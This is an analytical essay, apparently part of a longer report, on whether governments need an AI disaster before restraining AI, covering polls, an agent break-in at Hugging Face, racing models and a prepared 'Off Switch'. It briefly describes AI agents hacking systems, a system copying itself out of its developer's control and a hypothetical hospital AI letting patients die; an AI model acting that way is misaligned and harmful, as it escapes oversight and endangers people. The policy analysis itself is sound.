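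A split between the parties may be the more important change. In May, YouGov found that 77 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. In September, AP-NORC put the figures at about three-quarters and about half. The wider gap in September may again come from the different pollsters, but YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows a similar divergence over a longer period. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", which may have kept some of his supporters from becoming more worried.

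Most people wanted something milder than a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in a September poll that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent said slowing down would be good and 13 per cent said it would be bad. Support for a pause was lower in Politico's September poll, where 48 per cent wanted one and 31 per cent wanted development to continue.

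One poll result closely matches the incidents. In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 73 per cent of respondents saw a high risk of secure computer systems being hacked, compared with 65 per cent for the loss of many jobs and 33 per cent for human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Without results for the same question from before July, it is impossible to tell how much of the fear of hacking was new.

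In the midterm elections on 3 November, 56 per cent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't distinguish fear of uncontrolled agents from anger about electricity bills. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but their 56 Senate seats fall short of the 60 votes most bills need there, and Trump can veto whatever passes. In early December, AP found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas should become law. At about the same time, a new group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

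### How much the incidents resembled a focusing event

The break-in was sudden and revealed a possible future harm, which is enough to meet Birkland's second criterion. It was less clearly rare, since OpenAI expected such incidents to become more common and the disclosures of the following weeks supported that prediction. As with the air crashes of 1978 and 1979, the cluster of cases probably attracted more attention than a single case would have.

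The incidents fit the other two criteria less well. Their harm had no definable place or community, because agents that can break into one company's systems might be able to break into almost anyone's. The public also did not always learn of a breach when the industry did. Hugging Face announced the July intrusion within days, which left OpenAI little time to prepare its account. But some of Anthropic's breaches dated from April, and the company did not announce them until the end of July. A developer that finds its own breach can choose when and how to describe it.

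Above all, there are no reports that anyone was hurt, and the main evidence was a record of messages between programs, which is hard to make vivid on television. Some commentators wrote that the agents had formed a society or several civilisations, and the congressman Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the kill-switch bill, said the agents had used "kamikaze agents". Such language made the episode easier to picture, but it gave critics an exaggeration to attack, and the dispute over the metaphors competed with the argument about what to do.

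The cloning of Dolly the sheep had no victims either, but the bans on human cloning that followed threatened hardly anyone's interests. AI has hundreds of millions of users and the support of some of the world's richest companies and a president who regards it as an engine of the stock market. A demonstration of danger may not be enough to bring lasting restrictions against opposition that strong. After the November elections, *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* in the National Law Review advised companies that comprehensive legislation might remain out of reach "absent a major AI incident". It evidently did not count the break-in at Hugging Face as one.

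## Whether restraint on AI needs a disaster first

Many people who worry about AI expect governments to do little to restrain it until it has badly hurt someone. They argue that governments give up a valuable technology only after it has done visible harm, and that AI's most extreme risks, such as losing control of systems more capable than people, are abstract because nobody has experienced them.

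The conclusion also depends on the often unstated assumption that a warning shot would come before the catastrophe, that people would understand it, and that governments would have enough time to respond.

### Whether the danger is too abstract to act on

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised the state's governor that policy can rest on prediction as well as on observed harm. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage. To predict harm from AI, they recommend simulations, comparisons with past cases, and tests in which researchers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

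The nuclear example is less helpful for AI than it looks, because physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions and nobody has a comparable theory of how a very advanced AI system would behave. Bommasani and colleagues accept that the evidence on loss of control is inconclusive. Some experts conclude from it that large-scale harm is decades away, while others think such harm could come within months. Early measures might prove unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence might leave no time to act. This is a strong reason to start collecting evidence now and a weaker reason to impose an immediate ban.

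Another reply to the first premise is that leaders will act sooner on AI because the danger includes them. Politicians could put off acting until after a reactor accident or an oil spill because neither was likely to kill them. But an AI system that escaped human control might kill everyone, and leaders who understood this might take the risk as seriously as a possible war with a rival power.

Nuclear weapons offer only weak support for this reply, because leaders who fear a technology may want to have it first. Governments understood what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had tested one, and that understanding led the United States to build the bomb before Germany could. After the war, the Americans and the Soviets both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but by then they had seen Hiroshima, and they never agreed on terms.

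The reply also assumes that people come to fear something by following an argument, but an event they can feel often changes their minds more than history or a forecast does. A minister might accept that AI could kill everyone and still spend the week on hospital waiting lists. Some people who make this objection add that a realistic film, story or video game might be enough. That would avoid the need for victims, although the industry could easily dismiss such a work as fiction.

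A staged demonstration would be harder to dismiss. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, lists among its research questions how to set up controlled scenarios that are convincing as warning shots but not dangerous. Dolly's birth suggests that a harmless demonstration can change the law, at least where hardly anyone would lose from a ban. But sceptics can say that the researchers contrived their laboratory results.

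### Whether governments act only after harm

The second premise is too strong as a general rule. The Antarctic Treaty and the American ban on CFCs in most spray cans both came without a disaster. The premise is more plausible for AI, because those restraints required giving up little, while AI is already worth a great deal to companies and armies. Barnett and Scher, who favour an eventual worldwide halt, concede that the closest precedents often involve technologies with modest short-term benefits. They expect AI to be extremely useful well before the point where they think it has to stop.

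A harm short of catastrophe might move governments to act. If AI put many people out of work, voters might turn against it even if no system had escaped control. But they might ask for restrictions on replacing workers, or for compensation, and neither would stop a company from training a more dangerous model.

People who expect a disaster to bring restraint also disagree about which past disaster is the best guide. Pessimists point to COVID-19, which left the world little better prepared for the next pandemic. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, an online forum post, argues that Three Mile Island is a better comparison. It credits that accident, which killed no one, with regulation that made new American reactors too expensive to build. The post suggests that the responses differed because the public can blame an industry for a meltdown, whereas a pandemic looks like a natural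 event. It adds that large technology companies are already unpopular.

The point about blame is good, but Three Mile Island is a poor example, because American nuclear power was already in decline before the accident. Commenters on the post raised other doubts. One noted that civilian nuclear regulation left military programmes largely alone, and thought an AI accident might similarly lead to a ban on the public buying powerful chips while the laboratories carried on. Another pointed out that a country can prevent meltdowns at home by closing its own reactors, but if it stopped its own AI research it would still be exposed to systems built elsewhere.

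Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in Singapore that if AI caused a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, people would say "shut it down". Trillions of dollars of investment would then go to waste, he said, and he offered this as a reason to act earlier (Computer Weekly, *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*). If he is right, AI companies have a financial interest in preventing the first disaster. But the backlash would hit careful companies too, so each company's own caution would protect only part of its investment.

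### Whether anyone would recognise the warning

Even if governments need a warning shot, they may not get one. The pseudonymous author titotal (2024) is optimistic that they will, in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, named after a video-game player famous for charging into a fight before his team was ready. titotal expects some advanced AI systems to be foolish or faulty in places, as some very intelligent people are. If any are hostile, titotal thinks the reckless ones will probably attack first and fail, which could frighten countries into cooperating. titotal calls all of this speculation about technology that doesn't exist yet.

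*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that a weaker AI system might cause a disaster but doubts that it would lead to the right response. In the book's view, a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so a clear AI disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. The industry could then explain the disaster as a problem with weak systems. If a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping with a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might use the disaster as a reason to go faster. They might say that the danger was the terrorist, that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics, and that a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

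*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses COVID-19 as a precedent for a disaster that brought little restraint. In August 2025 the book's supplement said that gain-of-function research continued largely unrestricted around the world, even though it might have caused the pandemic. The American funding ban of July 2026 has since weakened this example, but the ban came more than six years after the outbreak and covers only federal money.

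Small incidents can also make people less alarmed by later ones. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls this the Lemoine Effect, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was conscious. Worrying behaviour tends to appear first in weak systems, where it looks unimpressive, and researchers get used to it. When a stronger system later does the same thing more competently, it seems familiar. People can also take a near miss as evidence of danger or, because nothing terrible happened, as evidence of safety.

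*The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025) describes how a disaster that killed thousands could still fail as a warning. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. She imagines a system that controls equipment in intensive care units and lets patients die because it calculates that this would reduce costs and suffering. The news would come from one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut and another a bad software update, and a victim's family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the cause, most people would have settled on an explanation or lost interest.

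Her example of a warning that worked is the release of ChatGPT, which led her to leave a job in another field. She had studied what linguists and computer scientists thought a machine would need to use language like a person, so she knew at once why the chatbot mattered. She concludes that the better people already understand the danger, the more a warning shot affects them.

Her own reaction is weak evidence for this, since most voters will never study linguistics. But the general claim fits the response to the break-in at Hugging Face, which people who already feared uncontrolled AI saw as a warning and others saw as a badly contained test. The cause in her hospital case is also unclear, a problem that better reporting could partly fix. If hospitals had to report serious failures of AI equipment to one office, somebody might notice the pattern within days.

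### When a shock speeds up a race

A shock can also make rivals hurry. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States responded by spending much more on science and rockets. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that a warning shot would not slow a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the intellectual work people can.

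In the model, two rivals must each decide whether to deploy AGI first. Deployment costs *I* and wins a prize worth *V*. The system is safe with probability *p*. If it is unsafe, both sides suffer damage *D*, whoever deployed it. In the simplest case, the winner takes the whole prize, and the two sides can expect:

- Leader: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − *p*)*D*

Each side compares leading with following. The expected damage, (1 − *p*)*D*, is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the choice. Leading is better whenever the prize, *V*, is greater than *I*/*p*. But the leader expects a net gain only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*. Between these two thresholds, each side deploys even though it expects a net loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". It widens as *D* grows, because a worse catastrophe raises the second threshold but not the first.

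A shock speeds up the race if each side believes that its own system would be safer than its rival's. Each side then expects a greater risk of catastrophe if it waits than if it leads. The threshold for racing falls to (*I* − *D*(*p*₁ − *p*₂))/*p*₁, where *p*₁ is the chance that one's own system is safe and *p*₂ the chance that the rival's is. The worse the catastrophe seems, the more reason each side has to race. Several heads of AI companies have justified their work in roughly this way.

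The table gives an invented example with *I* = 10 and *p* = 0.8. It shows how large the prize must be before a side deploys, first with damage of 100 and then after a shock has persuaded everyone that the damage would be 200.

| Situation | Damage of 100 | Damage of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival is certain to deploy and equally safe | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Rival is certain to deploy but seems less safe (0.75) | 6.25 | 0 |
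| Rival has an even chance of never deploying | 25 | 37.5 |
| No rival | 37.5 | 62.5 |

The third row departs from Tan's model, which assumes that if one side waits, the other will deploy. His result depends mostly on this assumption, because if the rival might hold back, waiting offers some chance of avoiding the catastrophe, so the damage no longer cancels out and a shock makes both sides more cautious. Tan notes that in 2025 Abraham, Kavner and Moon, at the RAND Corporation, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that restraint can be stable when the expected harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. He explains the difference by saying that their model describes rivals who can still choose whether to race, while his starts with the race under way. Whether the United States and China can still choose is a political question that can't be settled with algebra.

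The model also treats a shock as news about how bad a catastrophe would be, but an accident could equally show that catastrophe is more likely than people thought. That would lower *p*, which does not cancel out. If *p* fell from 0.8 to 0.4 for both sides, the threshold in the first row would double to 25. That is still well below the level at which deployment made sense for either side, but the race would slow a little.

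Finally, both sides suffer the same damage in the model, although a real accident usually hurts some people more than others. If voters, courts or regulators punish the company responsible, it suffers a harm that its rivals do not, and that harm does not cancel out either. The blame discussed in the forum post may restrain companies within one country, but it would do less to restrain two governments that each suspect the other of continuing in secret.

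Tan accepts that a severe shock could help if it led governments to change the payoffs. He proposes that developers deposit a large sum in advance and lose it if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. Governments could also guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example with damage of 100, a guaranteed share of 40 per cent would raise the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the best level for the two sides together. But the model assumes that the winner gains overwhelming power, and it is hard to see how either country could believe such a promise from a rival in that position.

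### How far AI could advance while governments negotiate

Earlier restraints give some idea of how long governments take to respond to a shock. The table below shows the time from the Exxon Valdez spill to the Madrid Protocol, from Chernobyl to Italy's vote against nuclear power, and from the news of Dolly to the Council of Europe's cloning protocol.

These delays can be compared with the speed of AI progress. One common measure is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the length of the tasks the best systems complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 4.2 months.

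| Restraint | Shock to signature or vote | Doublings | Shock to full effect | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning protocol | 11 months | 2.5 | 48 months | 11 |
| Italy's vote | 18 months | 4 | 44 to 56 months | 10 to 13 |
| Madrid Protocol | 30 months | 7 | 106 months | 25 |

"Full effect" means entry into force for the two treaties and the closure of the last reactors in 1990 for Italy. The doublings are approximate.

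Suppose the best AI systems at the time of a shock could reliably do tasks that take a person one hour. If governments negotiated a treaty as fast as they did on cloning, systems would be doing six-hour tasks by the time it was ready to sign. If they moved at the speed of the Madrid Protocol, systems would be doing tasks that take a person about 150 hours, nearly a month of full-time work. By then, the rules might describe systems that companies had replaced long before.

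The last column mainly shows that the comparison becomes meaningless over long periods. Twenty-five doublings would turn one hour into more than 3,000 years, and the trend can't sensibly be extended that far. Even the shorter extrapolations are uncertain. METR, whose measurements the British estimate draws on, warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Its January figures for the whole period since 2019 imply a longer doubling time of about six and a half months, which would give roughly two, three and five doublings before signature or a vote.

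Some negotiations take much longer. Al-Sibai's *Former Google CEO Warns AI Could Endanger Humanity Within Five Years* quotes Eric Schmidt as saying that it took 18 years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki to get a treaty on nuclear testing.

But treaties are the slowest kind of response. Clinton's order on cloning, Germany's reactor moratorium and OpenAI's first pause each came within about a month of the news that prompted it. Whoever made each decision already had the authority to stop something and didn't need a rival's consent. A government that wanted to halt AI training quickly would need the same authority and would have to know where the training was happening.

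### Preparing before anything happens

As a middle position between waiting for a disaster and demanding a ban now, governments could prepare a halt in advance and use it when there is political support. Barnett and Scher call the necessary laws, institutions and technical systems an "Off Switch". They think people who disagree about whether to stop AI should still be able to agree that stopping it ought to be possible.

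The proposed halt has three stages. Governments would first deal with any immediate emergency, such as a system that had copied itself out of its developer's control. They would then pause AI development for months or years, largely by controlling the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. The pause would give countries time to negotiate the third stage, a longer moratorium. The United States could pause alone at first if its companies were far enough ahead, but otherwise China would have to pause at the same time. The halt could also have several levels, so that a minor incident did not stop everything.

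Chatham House recommends similar preparation because crises speed up the use of existing procedures but rarely create new ones. One model for an agreed trigger comes from banking. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, regulators began to score the world's largest banks on how much damage their failure would do. A bank whose score passes a set level automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital. Similarly, an AI agreement could require a pause after a particular test result or type of incident, without a new political decision. If the trigger were based on what a system can do, the pause could come before anyone was hurt.

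The main difficulty with the middle position is that the banking rules came after a crisis. An Off Switch would require governments to track chips, inspect data centres and take on new powers over some of the world's richest companies. Barnett and Scher think the hardest part is getting key decision-makers to support this. Preparation therefore needs some of the political will that a disaster is supposed to create, though probably much less than a halt does, since companies could continue their work in the meantime.

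Choosing the trigger is also hard. A trigger that is too sensitive will cause harmful false alarms and lose people's trust, while one that is not sensitive enough may bring the pause too late. Several AI companies have published their own danger thresholds, but Bommasani and colleagues think it is too early to know whether these promises will bring real accountability. An Off Switch would also give great power to whoever controlled it, and it might stop working if developers released dangerous models that anyone could download.

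Even partial preparation could affect what governments do after a shock, because they tend to adopt whatever is ready. One reply to the forum post warned that a law Congress wrote in a hurry might accidentally forbid the most promising safety research and encourage the most dangerous work. Experts could find such mistakes more easily if they had time to criticise a draft. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the invasion of Iraq after the September 2001 attacks as proof that a prepared group can use a shock to pursue a goal it already had, even one that has little to do with the shock. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence could benefit from an unrelated AI accident in the same way, but so could companies with a plan to build faster.

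### Whether it is wrong to hope for a disaster

Some people who believe that only a warning shot will bring restraint have started to hope for one. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* expresses sympathy for those who hope that a dangerous system will fail and kill ten million people instead of everyone, so that the world gets a second chance.

Elmore finds this callous. She wants to prevent disasters, and she thinks looking for the benefits of one distracts people from that work. It would also be hard to justify to the victims that experts knew about the danger but assumed the public would not understand it until enough people had died.

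The best defence of hoping for a smaller AI disaster is that ten million deaths are far fewer than eight billion, but this assumes that the smaller disaster would prevent the larger one. The history of other technologies gives little reason for confidence that it would. Many disasters changed nothing, and others led only to safety rules. An AI disaster might even speed up the race to develop AI.

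Privately hoping for a disaster does no damage by itself, but it can affect what people do. A researcher who thought a small accident would be useful might do less to prevent it, and an official might delay a difficult bill until the public was frightened enough to support it. People who prepare for a disaster while trying to prevent it avoid this problem. A register of advanced chips, an office that collects incident reports and a legal power to stop a training run would be just as useful if political support came from an election or a convincing experiment instead.
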